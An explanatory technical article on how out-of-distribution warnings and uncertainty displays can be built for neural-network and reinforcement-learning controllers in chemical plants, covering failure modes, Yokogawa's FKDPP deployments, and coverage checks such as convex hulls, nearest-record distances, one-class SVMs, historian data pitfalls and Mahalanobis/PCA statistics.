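# Displaying uncertainty and out-of-distribution warnings for learned plant controllers

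## What is a learned plant controller, and why can it fail on unfamiliar conditions?

A learned plant controller is a program that controls an industrial process using a trained neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a computer has fitted to examples. Some learned controllers open and close valves directly. Others set targets for simpler controllers to hold, or supply forecasts that a conventional controller uses to choose its moves. All of them depend on their examples, so their output can be unreliable when the plant enters conditions that the examples did not include. The network still produces a number in those conditions, and it looks no different from a reliable one.

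An out-of-distribution warning alerts the plant's operator that the controller is facing conditions unlike those it was trained on, so that a person can take over while there is still time. The warning is usually part of a wider display of uncertainty, which shows how far the operator can rely on the controller at the moment. Few researchers appear to have studied such displays in working control rooms, and most of the evidence comes from simulated plants and other kinds of automation.

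### The control room and its loops

A chemical plant runs day and night, and a small crew of operators watches it from a control room. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels. A distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers linked to the operators' screens, collects these measurements and sends commands back, mostly to valves. The deployments described below all use products from the Japanese company Yokogawa, which sells a DCS named CENTUM. Yokogawa (2025) reports more than 30,000 CENTUM systems in over 100 countries since 1975. A DCS also has interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action unless certain conditions hold, and it works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment.

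Feedback loops handle most of a plant's minute-to-minute control. Each loop adjusts a valve to keep a measurement at a target value, called the setpoint. The usual loop is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which moves the valve according to the size of the gap between setpoint and measurement, the gap's accumulated total over time and its rate of change. According to Yokogawa (2022), PID control works poorly when several disturbances happen at once, such as a change in the weather together with a change in the raw material, or when setpoints change often. Operators then switch the loop off and work the valve by hand.

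Many plants run model predictive control above their PID loops. Yokogawa (2018) defines it as control of several variables based on predictions from models of how the plant responds over time. At each step, the program forecasts the next stretch of operation for various possible moves, picks the moves that keep the forecast closest to its targets without crossing any limit, applies the first of them and starts again. Its output usually goes to the PID loops as setpoints. The industry's broader name for this layer is advanced process control. Yokogawa says it works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in material composition and changes in machinery. Conventional control therefore also has trouble with unfamiliar conditions, though neural networks changed the form of the problem.

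The plant stores its measurements, setpoints and valve positions in a database called the historian. Engineers train networks on these records or in simulators built from them.

In this invented example, a distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling. Steam heats the bottom, the lighter component rises as vapour, and the heavier one drains out below. The feed rate averages 100 tonnes per hour (t/h) with a standard deviation of 10 t/h, so about two-thirds of readings lie between 90 and 110 t/h. The steam rate stays close to 0.2 tonnes per tonne of feed, and the residual, its deviation from that rule, has a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h. Once a minute, a learned controller reads the instruments and adjusts the steam, and the plant's data historian records a row, which adds up to just over a million rows in two years.

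### Where the network sits

A neural network can enter this column's control in three places, and the choice affects what an operator could later check.

A learned network can replace the plant model inside model predictive control. An optimizer then uses the network to predict the effects of different steam flows, such as 21 or 22 t/h, and picks the flow with the best predicted result. Such a controller makes explicit forecasts, which anyone can compare with what the column does afterwards.

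A learned controller can also be a policy, a function that turns the present measurements directly into a valve position. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. The program tries actions, usually on a simulator, receives a numerical reward for good results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. Once installed, a policy does not need to forecast anything, so operators have no forecast to look at unless the designers add a separate model.

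A supervisory network chooses setpoints for the PID loops, which control the valves. The loops still react to disturbances, which slightly reduces the effect of the network's mistakes, but they will hold a bad setpoint just as they would a good one. Yokogawa's product range similarly distinguishes between AI that sets valve positions, AI that enters setpoints in place of the operator, and AI that only proposes setpoints to a person.

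### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Conditions are in-distribution when they resemble the controller's training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they do not. This resemblance covers both the measurements and how the plant responds to control actions. It is a matter of degree, and it is not the same as safety, because a controller may work well at a feed rate outside its training data and may have learned something wrong about an ordinary one.

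Noise is also different from ignorance. At a feed of 100 t/h, the column's rule gives 20 t/h of steam, but the flow in a given minute may be 19.6 or 20.7. That scatter is noise in the plant, and it remains however many records are collected. Ignorance is the model's lack of information about which rule holds, and more records reduce it. From 100 independent readings near the normal feed, an engineer can estimate the average steam flow there with a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 0.05 t/h, although individual readings will still vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 t/h.

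If feed follows a normal distribution, two years of operation contain about half an hour at or above 140 t/h. An engineer could fit a straight line to 100 independent, typical records and extend it to that rate, and the textbook formula would give the line's height there with a standard error of only 0.2 t/h. But the formula is valid only if the relationship stays linear. If the column begins to flood at 130 t/h, meaning that vapour rises fast enough to hold the liquid up, the relationship changes and the standard error no longer indicates how wrong the line could be. A display based on noise alone, or on a formula like this one, would show a narrow uncertainty band where the controller has the least data.

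The column can leave its training data in four ways. The jump to 140 t/h is a move to a new operating region, because it takes one measurement to a value where the historian has almost no data. A simple minimum/maximum check would catch a feed of 160 t/h, which two years of normal operation would almost certainly never reach. It would miss 140 t/h, because that stray half-hour of readings has already extended the recorded range.

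A new combination of familiar values is harder to notice, because an operator who scans one gauge at a time would see nothing wrong. If the feed reads 110 t/h and the steam 18 t/h, each is about one standard deviation from its own average. The combination is very unusual, though, because 110 t/h of feed normally goes with 22 t/h of steam, and a gap of 4 t/h is eight times the usual residual.

A change in plant dynamics may not show up in any single set of readings. If deposits build up on the heating surface, or a maintenance crew fits a larger steam valve, the same command has a different effect. Yet feed, steam and temperature can all be at values that appear thousands of times in the plant's historian. A warning system therefore has to track how the plant responds to commands for some minutes before it can detect the change.

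A faulty sensor can also make the controller fail. If the feed meter sticks at 100 t/h while the real feed rises to 125 t/h, the controller keeps supplying 20 t/h of steam when the column needs 25 t/h. The row recorded in the historian looks ideal except for any effects that other instruments detect. A drifting meter can instead make a normal plant look strange. The usual remedy is to switch to fallback control, the simpler control that runs when the learned controller is off, but this helps little if the fallback reads the same faulty meter.

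### How a network goes wrong out there

*The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* (Turner and Guiver, 2003) gives ten reasons never to use neural networks in any control system that directly affects a plant. Turner and Guiver worked for Aspentech, which was selling a controller built on the alternative they proposed, and parts of the paper read like a sales document. But several of its arguments are mathematical, so a reader can check them without trusting the company.

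Their central quantity is the gain, the change in a process variable per unit change in a valve or flow. If one extra t/h of steam warms the bottom of the column by 2 °C, and the bottom is 1 °C too cold, a controller that inverts its model divides the error by the gain and adds 0.5 t/h of steam.

Networks of that period mostly used units shaped like the hyperbolic tangent, an S-curve that flattens at both ends. Far enough from the training data, every unit is on a flat part of its curve, so the network's response is also flat. Turner and Guiver point out that a model gain of zero implies an infinite controller gain. With a model gain of 0.02 instead of 2, the controller in the example would calculate a steam increase of 50 t/h to correct a single degree, although the column normally uses only 20 t/h in total. Turner and Guiver argue that no training method will remove the flat regions, because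 they come from the shape of the units.

Getting the sign of the gain wrong is worse. If the network puts the gain at −2 instead of 2, the controller cuts the steam by 0.5 t/h when the column is 1 °C too cold. The temperature drops another degree, so the error is now 2 °C and the next cut is twice as large. If the column responded fully within each minute, the error would double every minute. Turner and Guiver describe this as "valves closing when they should be opening". They add that known methods of training a network to respect the sign of a gain check it at only a small sample of points and don't guarantee it between them.

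A model with two valves and two targets can also fail in a way that checks on individual gains can miss. Suppose the model's gains are 1 and 1 for the first target, and 1 and 1.01 for the second. The two valves then have almost the same effect on both targets, so raising the first target by one unit while holding the second still requires moving one valve by +101 units and the other by −100. Turner and Guiver warn that a network can produce near-matching gains like these when it extrapolates, and that hard limits on each gain do not protect against this.

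A learned controller's output can also saturate. A policy network commonly ends in a function that keeps its output within the valve's range, 0 to 100% open. An unfamiliar input can push the output to one end of that range. The valve then stays fully open or fully shut and hardly responds to further changes in the measurements, which looks to the operator like a firm decision.

A controller also cannot simply stay within the conditions covered by its data. Model predictive control has to predict the effects of moves the plant has not yet made, and it must make assumptions about future disturbances. Turner and Guiver plotted historical records of one manipulated variable against one disturbance to show how a planned setpoint change can cross a region with no records. The optimizer can be using the network to predict unfamiliar states while the plant's current state is still ordinary, so an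 OOD warning based only on current measurements would miss the problem.

Zero gain far from the data is less typical than it was, because many newer networks use units that continue in straight lines instead of flattening. The slope of those lines still depends a good deal on chance in training, and the gain can still have the wrong sign. The paper offers little evidence from operation. It shows the gain curve of one network trained on industrial data and attributes the curve's peaks to where the records lay rather than to how the process behaves. It compares this curve with the smoother one from its own model on polypropylene data, and adds simulated product changes and a customer's endorsement from a polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen. It reports no trial in which both kinds of model control the same plant.

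Their alternative is the integral of an ordinary network, built so that its gains stay within limits the engineer has set. Outside the training data, it extrapolates in a straight line, which prevents wild moves but can still be inaccurate. In the invented column, for example, extra steam improves the separation below the flood point but worsens it above. A model whose gain may never change sign would be wrong above that point, and its smooth output would give no warning of the error.

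One of the ten complaints is relevant to warnings. Turner and Guiver observe that engineers who put neural controllers into real plants always had to suppress them somehow. They cite a patent in which the controller blends the network with a second model, which takes over where the network extrapolates. They ask why anyone would get into a car whose driver needed such protection in unusual conditions. A more charitable reading is that those engineers knew their networks' limits and had built a response to them. Such blending needs a running measure of how far the plant has moved from the training data. An operator's warning would also be based on a measure of this kind, called an OOD score.

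### Where learned control runs now

The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan that makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The column belonged to JSR until ENEOS Materials took over the business in April 2022. Neither PID nor advanced process control had been able to control two of its valves, which govern the liquid level and the use of waste heat, so operators adjusted them by hand. An algorithm from Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The companies called this a world first, based on Yokogawa's own survey.

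Yokogawa describes the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), as reinforcement learning and does not call it a neural network in its accounts of the trial and what followed. "Kernel" normally refers to a different technique, which computes an output from the similarity between the present state and stored samples. Turner and Guiver's points about the gains of neural networks may therefore not apply directly to FKDPP, but it still depends on the conditions it was trained on.

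Those conditions came from a simulator that Yokogawa built from the plant's design information. The team then tested the resulting policy on live data and past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and asked veteran operators whether its instructions satisfied them. For a time, operators typed its proposed valve positions into the DCS themselves. The policy got direct control only after that, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response to malfunctions of the AI. Other projects build the simulator from operating records. A diagram in PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), for example, shows an FKDPP policy learning on a simulator derived from two years of process history. This difference matters for warnings because "unlike the training data" can mean that conditions are unlike anything in the simulator, or that the real plant responds differently from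 the simulator.

Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller had run for almost a year, through outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and that ENEOS Materials was formally adopting it. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa also claimed that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, which would be evidence that it tolerates changed dynamics. But a later Yokogawa customer story, *"A world's first" is now routine*, reports that a new, more stable version went into use after a shutdown, in April 2022. Perhaps the old model could have stayed in use and the engineers preferred a better one. Either way, the claim is weak evidence of robustness to a changed plant, because neither account gives the size of the modifications or describes a test of the old model on the modified plant.

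A larger installation followed in October 2025, when Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, again after training on a simulator. In initial results, the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5% less electricity, and needed much less manual intervention. A detailed evaluation was still under way. FKDPP also has smaller uses. ISA, the International Society of Automation, has published a case study of FKDPP in a factory's heating and ventilation from early 2020, and Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) lists fermentation as another use.

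Yokogawa then put CENTUM R7.02 on sale on 19 November 2026 with AI functions as standard, according to its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) adds that the AI runs as a block inside the same field controller that executes the ordinary loops, and that operators follow it from their usual workstation, as they would a PID loop. AI agents wrote this French news summary, and no person read it before publication.

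That likeness is convenient but a little worrying. A PID loop has no training data, so a screen designed for one has no place to show that conditions are outside the data a controller was trained on. Yokogawa's representative said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that staff must still monitor the plant from the control room, as they do with conventional control. Yet none of the company's announcements of the trial, the adoption or the Fadhili project describes an indicator that the AI has entered unfamiliar conditions. The June 2025 plans for this generation of CENTUM include predicting deviations from expected values, which could serve a similar purpose, but Yokogawa presents this as process monitoring and does not connect it with the AI's training data. R7.02 also has a function that estimates product quality and displays the weight of each input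 in the estimate. These weights help explain the estimate but do not show whether the inputs are familiar. The products may still have an indicator, since press releases leave out much that manuals contain, and Yokogawa's announcements are not evidence about other vendors' products.

Yokogawa's definition of this kind of AI includes the ability to handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". The definition does not specify that extent, and operators had to judge it for themselves during the 35-day trial. Several telephoned a colleague at the plant to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were free to stop it and return to normal DCS operation. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that their screens showed whether an unexpected move was a good one or a sign that the controller could not handle the situation.

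## How can plant records show which conditions the controller has seen?

Engineers can compare the plant's present state with the controller's training data and warn the operator when nothing in that data resembles it. They can do this without knowing what happens inside the network, using a table with one row per recorded minute and one column per variable, and a rule for deciding whether a new row is close enough to the old ones. The right table is harder to get than the rule, because most plants have only one large table, the historian, and its contents can differ a good deal from the training data.

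### Limits on each variable

The simplest rule stores a lowest and a highest value for every variable. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues, 2020) reports that most earlier work on optimising processes with such models used limits of this kind. In the invented distillation column, 98% of feed readings lie between about 77 and 123 t/h, and 98% of steam readings between about 15 and 25 t/h, so a feed of 85 t/h and a steam flow of 23 t/h both pass. But a feed of 85 t/h normally goes with 17 t/h of steam. The extra 6 t/h is twelve times the usual residual, and the historian contains no row with this combination.

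In this example the controller sets the steam, so its response to an ordinary feed rate is the unfamiliar part. A check that covers actions as well as measurements can catch this before the valve moves. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) builds the same idea into a controller for plant start-ups and product changes. The controller learns from old logs which pairs of state and action occurred, and it penalizes any departure from those pairs when it chooses a move.

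### The convex hull

For two variables, the convex hull of the data is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the recorded points. In any number of dimensions, it consists of every weighted average of the records, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The column's records form a narrow strip along the line where steam is 0.2 times feed. A feed of 85 t/h with 23 t/h of steam lies far outside that strip, so a hull check catches it.

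Because the hull includes averages of recorded points, it can include conditions the plant has never run in. Suppose the plant makes one product at 80 t/h and another at 120 t/h, and never runs in between. A feed of 100 t/h is the average of the two, so it lies inside the hull even though the controller has no data there. If the records follow a curve, the hull also includes the empty space on the inside of the curve.

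A hull check has the opposite problem when there are many variables. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiment that above roughly 100 dimensions a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the old ones. A hull check on several hundred plant measurements would therefore flag nearly every minute of normal operation. Correlation between the measurements does not help if each instrument adds its own noise, because tilting or stretching the axes does not change which points lie inside the hull. The check is practical only for a few well-chosen variables.

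### Distance to the nearest record

Another rule measures the distance from the present state to the most similar training record. Engineers first have to decide how to combine differences measured in different units. Suppose they treat 10 t/h of feed and 2 t/h of steam as equal steps. If the nearest record to the odd state has 95 t/h of feed and 21 t/h of steam, one step away in each, the distance is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4.

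Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, turn this distance into a score between 0 and 1. They name the method LADDR, for Laplacian distributed decay for reliability. Its formula is

L = exp(−2D), with D = √((x′ − x)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x′ − x)),

where x′ is the new state, x is the nearest training record and V is a diagonal table of settings, one per variable, that fixes how quickly the score falls in that direction. An exact match gives L = 1. With the column's steps as the scale, the odd state scores exp(−2.8), or 0.06. Chen and colleagues reject any prediction with a score below 0.5, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary, which corresponds to a distance of 0.35. An OOD score should rise with unfamiliarity, so a display would use 1 − L.

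LADDR was tested on a simulation of a sodium-cooled reactor, the Experimental Breeder Reactor II. In the simulated events, one of the reactor's two coolant pumps slows down, and a network estimates the temperature at the centre of the fuel, which operators generally cannot measure. The training data came from a tenth of 1,024 events in which the pump ended at 52 to 100% of its normal speed. In another 250 events, which were not used for training, the pump ended at 0 to 39%. Estimates within 10 °C of the simulated temperature counted as correct.

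| | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range used in training | 13,825 | 931 | 635 | 4,084 |
| Unseen scenarios | 6,865 | 3,783 | 400 | 3,487 |

In the unseen scenarios, LADDR rejected 35.5% of the correct estimates, and 5.5% of the estimates it accepted were wrong. In the familiar range, those figures were 6.3% and 4.4%. LADDR stopped about nine in ten of the wrong estimates in the unseen scenarios, but slightly more than half of the estimates it rejected there were correct. An operator warned of each rejection would therefore have received more false alarms than true ones. The test is a poor guide to whether unfamiliar conditions usually make a network wrong, because Chen and colleagues deliberately made their network inaccurate to give the filter errors to reject.

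Adjusting the settings in V to accept fewer wrong estimates makes LADDR reject more correct ones, and vice versa. LADDR rejected 10.5% of the correct estimates when the team tuned the settings to reject every wrong one, and 11.6% of the estimates it accepted were wrong when the team tuned them to keep every correct one. The tests involved only three variables, and LADDR is meant for networks without memory.

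Under this rule, a single old record can make nearby conditions look familiar. The column's half-hour at or above 140 t/h may all come from one incident, yet those thirty rows would give a high score the next time the column enters that range. Engineers can instead use the distance to the tenth or hundredth nearest record, but thirty consecutive minutes of one incident still count as thirty records. Density estimates address this more directly by scoring how often similar states occurred.

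Distances between single rows also miss a change in dynamics, and one way to catch it is to compare whole stretches of time. *Data coverage assessment on neural network based digital twins* (Wang, Dinh and Lin, 2023) describes work by Gurgen and Dinh that used dynamic time warping, a distance that lets one time series stretch or shrink to match another. In that work, the neural network's prediction error grew with the distance to the closest series in the training data.

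### A learned boundary

A one-class classifier is a program that learns a boundary from examples of one kind only, in this case the training records. The usual choice in process engineering is a one-class support vector machine (SVM). It places a smooth bump on some of the records, adds up the bumps at the new point and subtracts a threshold:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) − ρ.

The point is inside the boundary if f(x) is zero or more. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ, and the engineer chooses γ and ν. A larger γ makes the bumps narrower, so the boundary follows individual records more closely. (Schweidtmann and colleagues describe the opposite effect, which contradicts the formula they print.) ν caps the share of training records that may fall outside the boundary. Schweidtmann and colleagues set it to 0.03, which in the column would allow up to 43 minutes of ordinary operation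 a day to fall outside.

Schweidtmann and colleagues check the shape of the data before choosing between the hull and the classifier. They use persistent homology, which can be pictured as drawing a circle around every record and growing all the circles at the same rate. Records join into one cluster when their circles touch. A ring of records encloses a hole, which closes once the circles are large enough. Clusters and holes that persist over a wide range of circle sizes are probably real features of the data, and short-lived ones come from chance spacing. In the column with two products, records at 80 t/h would soon merge with each other, but they would stay separate from the 120 t/h cluster until the circles were much larger. If the analysis finds lasting holes or separate clusters, the method trains an SVM. Otherwise it uses the hull.

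To compare the two boundaries, the team trained small networks on eight artificial data sets with two variables and a known true answer. A global optimizer then searched for the lowest value each network predicted inside each boundary. On a banana-shaped data set, the search inside the hull ended in the hollow of the banana. The network predicted −5.2 there with an error of 8.52, so the true value was about +3.3. The error was 0.11 for the search inside the SVM's boundary. An optimizer looking for the lowest value tends to find places with large errors, because a prediction that is far too low looks like an excellent result.

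The homology check would not have prevented the banana error. It detects holes and gaps, and a banana has neither, so the method, if followed exactly, would have picked the hull in the case where the hull did worst. The hull also failed on a plain box of noisy data, with an error of 2.14 against 0.07 for the SVM, because it has to include every stray point. On the remaining sets the SVM was better or about equal. An engineer whose computer can run the SVM has little reason to use the hull, though choosing γ automatically remains difficult.

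The team also analysed about 10,000 samples from a sulphur recovery unit at Priolo in Italy. Their networks took 20 inputs, five flows at four moments each, and the training data had several lasting holes and a separate cluster. This is evidence that real plant data have shapes that a hull cannot represent. It does not show that the boundary improves control, since the team had no model of the unit and calculated only one control move.

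### How far beyond the data the controller still works

A controller may keep working for some distance outside the boundary around its data. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* (Bhadriraju, Kwon and Khan, 2023), presented at the annual meeting of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a way to measure that distance. The researchers fit a model to historical process data and use a support vector machine (SVM) to mark out its domain of applicability. They then start the controller from many random states at increasing distances outside that domain and record where it stops controlling the process effectively. This gives a margin, δ, beyond which they replace the flattened parts of the network's response with straight lines, much as Turner and Guiver's model does by design.

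δ is more useful to an operator than distance alone, because it would let a display separate unfamiliar conditions that the controller can probably handle from conditions where it has already failed in tests. The team demonstrated the method on a stirred-tank reactor, but their abstract gives no figures. Measuring δ also requires letting the controller fail safely, which in practice means using a simulator that is accurate outside the recorded data. Using the same δ for every direction can mislead. The hypothetical column might tolerate an unusually low feed well but flood soon after an unusually high one, so a single δ would have to be set for the worse direction.

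*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) calculates a limit on the learned model's error at each combination of state and action, which should hold with high probability. The calculation assumes that error changes smoothly, so that nearby combinations have similar errors, but events such as flooding break this assumption.

### The controller's data and the historian's data

All these checks compare current conditions with a reference table, and the historian is often the wrong table to use. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) notes that safety and cost rule out running a partly trained controller on a production plant. Controllers therefore have to learn from simulation or recorded data. The butadiene controller at Yokkaichi learned on a simulator, so the plant's historian is not a record of the conditions the controller saw in training.

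Some controllers learn from both plant logs and simulated records. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for coal-fired boilers on operators' logs and on the output of a simulator fitted to those logs. They discarded simulated records where a little random noise in the input changed the simulator's output a lot, and penalised the remaining ones in regions where the logs had little data. The system went into use at four power plants in China. The controller's reference table should include the simulated records that passed this filter, labelled as simulated.

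Other networks learn without plant records. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a network learns to imitate a conventional predictive controller. It trains on the outputs that controller calculates for states sampled from a region worked out before training.

A check against the wrong table can give false warnings or miss real problems. If the simulator covered feeds of up to 160 t/h, a check against the historian would warn at 155 t/h even though the controller's training included that rate. Missed warnings are more dangerous. If the historian holds a month of operation with a fouled heating surface but the simulator never represented fouling, the same check would not warn when the fouling returns. Engineers can avoid both errors by saving the exact training table with every version of the controller and checking against that. A second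 check against the historian is still useful, because the simulator's accuracy has not been tested against plant data in states that occur only in the simulator.

### Why a historian misleads

Even when a controller learned entirely from plant records, the historian can misrepresent what happened in the plant. Many historians discard readings to save space. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, examined the common "swinging door" method, which stores a point only when a straight line can no longer pass close enough to all the recent readings. The historian later fills in the missing readings with straight lines between the stored points. Because it compresses feed and steam separately, a reconstructed row can pair feed and steam values that never occurred together.

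In tests on three flow records from BP, compression shifted the averages slightly and reduced the variance. Thornhill and colleagues advise against analysing data compressed more than threefold. In an archive from Celanese Canada, only five of 21 variables met that standard, and the worst was compressed by a factor of 93.8. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) reports that compression reduced the standard deviation of synthetic signals by 8%, and that aggressive settings lost 35% of brief anomalies.

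An eight per cent drop in the apparent standard deviation matters at the edge of the data. If the column's residual appears to have a standard deviation of 0.46 t/h instead of 0.5, a limit at four standard deviations moves from 2 t/h to 1.84 t/h. Live readings, which are not compressed, would cross it three to four times as often. Averaging distorts the record more. If steam runs at 23 t/h for ten minutes and 17 t/h for the rest of an hour, the hourly average of 18 t/h hides the excursion.

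Many plants have switched compression off now that storage is cheap. But *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide by refinery engineers and academics, warns that older data in the same archive may still be compressed.

The next problem is that good control removes variation from the records. Continuous plants are designed to run at steady state, so a million rows may describe a single condition. In the invented column, steam always follows feed, so the records hardly show what extra steam does at a constant feed. Feedback can even reverse the apparent effect. Siang and colleagues retell an example from MacGregor about a column whose controller adjusts reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top. More reflux makes the product purer, but the controller adds reflux whenever purity drops. High reflux therefore goes with low purity in the records, and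 a carelessly built model learns the relationship backwards. Coverage checks would not flag these conditions, because the records contain many examples of them.

A long record may contain little informative data, as with an oil well described in *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019). Most of the well's history was steady, so the modellers had to search for a period in which the pressure changed. In the period they used, it ranged from 75 to 80 kgf/cm². Immediately afterwards, the well ran for 34 days at around 85 kgf/cm², where its steady behaviour was quite different. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) recommends combining many short, informative pieces of an archive, because the uninformative data in one very long record outweigh the rest.

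Start-ups and upsets supply much of the missing variety. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) points out that historians contain repeated changes between operating conditions, carried out by different operators or under different controller settings. These make up a small share of the rows, though, and engineers often delete them by accident. For example, someone may try to remove shutdowns by dropping every row with a feed below some limit. Siang and colleagues explain that this also deletes upsets and instrument faults that happened while the plant was running. The controller never sees these events, even though the historian recorded them.

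The historian omits some of what determines the plant's behaviour. The feed may contain more of the heavy component this week, and no instrument measures it. In the coal plants, parts of the boiler are too hot for sensors, and the chemistry of the coal affects combustion. Laboratory results help, but they arrive hours or days after someone takes the sample, so an engineer who files them under their arrival time matches them with the wrong plant state.

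Old rows may also describe equipment the plant no longer uses. After a maintenance crew fits a larger steam valve, the records from before the change still resemble current conditions, making them seem familiar. Engineers can mark each row with the equipment in use at the time and leave out the rows that no longer apply.

### Adding new records

Plants change, so engineers will want to update the reference table, but adding each day's data automatically can suppress warnings about faults. Suppose a fault makes the column run for a while at 85 t/h of feed with 23 t/h of steam, and the system adds those rows to the table that night. The next morning, the same fault produces no warning. With a hull, one such row is enough to cause this, and it can bring other abnormal states inside the hull too. A feed of 100 t/h with 23 t/h of steam is six standard deviations from the rule, but it is now inside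 because it lies halfway between the faulty row and a normal one at 115 and 23. An SVM tolerates some stray rows, but a long upset will move its boundary too.

The controller doesn't learn from new plant records until engineers retrain it, as Zhan and colleagues do every few months, so a table of the conditions it has seen should change only then. Even then, a record of an upset doesn't show that anyone handled it well, and a controller trained on it may copy a poor response. Someone therefore needs to approve such records before they are used for retraining. Siang and colleagues describe control systems with a similar step, in which an operator must accept a laboratory result before the system uses it to correct an estimate. Engineers could review unusual stretches of operation in the same way and keep the rejected ones in a separate table of known upsets.

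Slow changes are harder to stop with such a gate, because no single day looks unusual. If fouling raises the column's steam demand by 0.02 t/h each day, a reference averaged over the last 30 days lags by about 15 days, so the plant appears to be only 0.3 t/h from normal for as long as the fouling continues. With a reference fixed at the time of training, the gap reaches 4 t/h after 200 days, which is eight times the usual residual.

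## How do density estimates score how unusual a plant state is?

Unlike a nearest-record check, a density estimate takes account of how often similar states occurred. It is a function fitted to the controller's training data, and its value p(x) is high where records crowd together and low where they are sparse. Densities range over many powers of ten, so engineers use the negative logarithm as the OOD score:

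score(x) = −log p(x).

If the score is the negative natural logarithm of the density, a state with a thousandth of another's density scores 6.9 higher. The density is a probability per unit of feed and per unit of steam, so its size depends on the units. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of ordinary operation.

### A single bell curve

The simplest density is one Gaussian, the bell curve extended to several variables. If the invented column's feed and its steam residual vary independently, the score is a constant plus half of

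D² = ((feed − 100)/10)² + ((steam − 0.2 × feed)/0.5)².

D² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures each departure from the average in units of the normal variation in that direction. At a feed of 85 t/h with 23 t/h of steam, the feed is 1.5 standard deviations low and contributes 1.5², or 2.25. The steam is 6 t/h above the rule, which is 12 standard deviations, and contributes 144. The total of 146.25 is far over the limit of about 13.8, which 99.9% of states in normal operation stay below. Ordinary noise would still push D² over that limit for about a minute and a half a day.

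A feed of 140 t/h with the usual 28 t/h of steam gives a D² of 16, just over the limit, even though the historian contains half an hour of such records.

For any number of variables, the formula is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ holds the averages and S, the covariance matrix, holds the variance of each variable and the degree to which each pair varies together. When engineers estimate S from past records, the statistic is Hotelling's T², which MacGregor and Kourti (1995), in *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*, trace to work by Hotelling in 1947.

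*Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods* (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995) applied T² to a simulated polyethylene reactor with increasing fouling in its first zone. T² combined five variables, including molecular weight and conversion, in one chart and detected the fouling in every case. Separate charts would have missed two of the fouled samples, because each variable was within its own limits and only the combination was unusual.

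### Many correlated variables

A plant may have hundreds of instruments, but according to MacGregor and Kourti, only a few underlying events drive the process at any time, so the measurements largely repeat one another. This redundancy makes the Mahalanobis distance oversensitive. Suppose two thermometers sit side by side in the column. Both readings swing by several degrees, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.05 °C. If one thermometer drifts by 0.5 °C, the difference is ten standard deviations from normal and adds about 100 to D², although the drift may hardly matter to the controller. If two readings are exact duplicates, S has no inverse and D² can't be calculated.

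The usual remedy is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the measurements with weighted sums of them. The first sum, or component, varies as much as possible. The second varies as much as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Engineers keep the first few components and calculate two statistics:

T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ and SPE = Σ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Here tᵢ is the current value of a retained component, λᵢ is its variance during normal operation, and x̂ⱼ is the value of measurement j rebuilt from the retained components alone. SPE stands for squared prediction error, which some authors call Q.

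The column has only two variables, so an engineer would keep one component. With both variables scaled to unit variance, that component is roughly the column's throughput, feed and steam rising together, and it accounts for 98.5% of the variation. The two unusual states then give very different results:

| State | T² (99.9% limit 10.8) | SPE (99.9% limit 0.32) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed 85 t/h, steam 23 t/h | 0.0005 | 4.37 |
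| Feed 140 t/h, steam 28 t/h | 15.8 | 0.007 |

T² detects a familiar pattern at an unfamiliar size, while SPE detects a broken pattern, so it is the one that responds to a wholly new kind of event. An engineer who installs only one will miss half of the cases in the table. According to *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control*, a 2025 paper on tuning these charts, SPE usually signals first when a process goes out of control.

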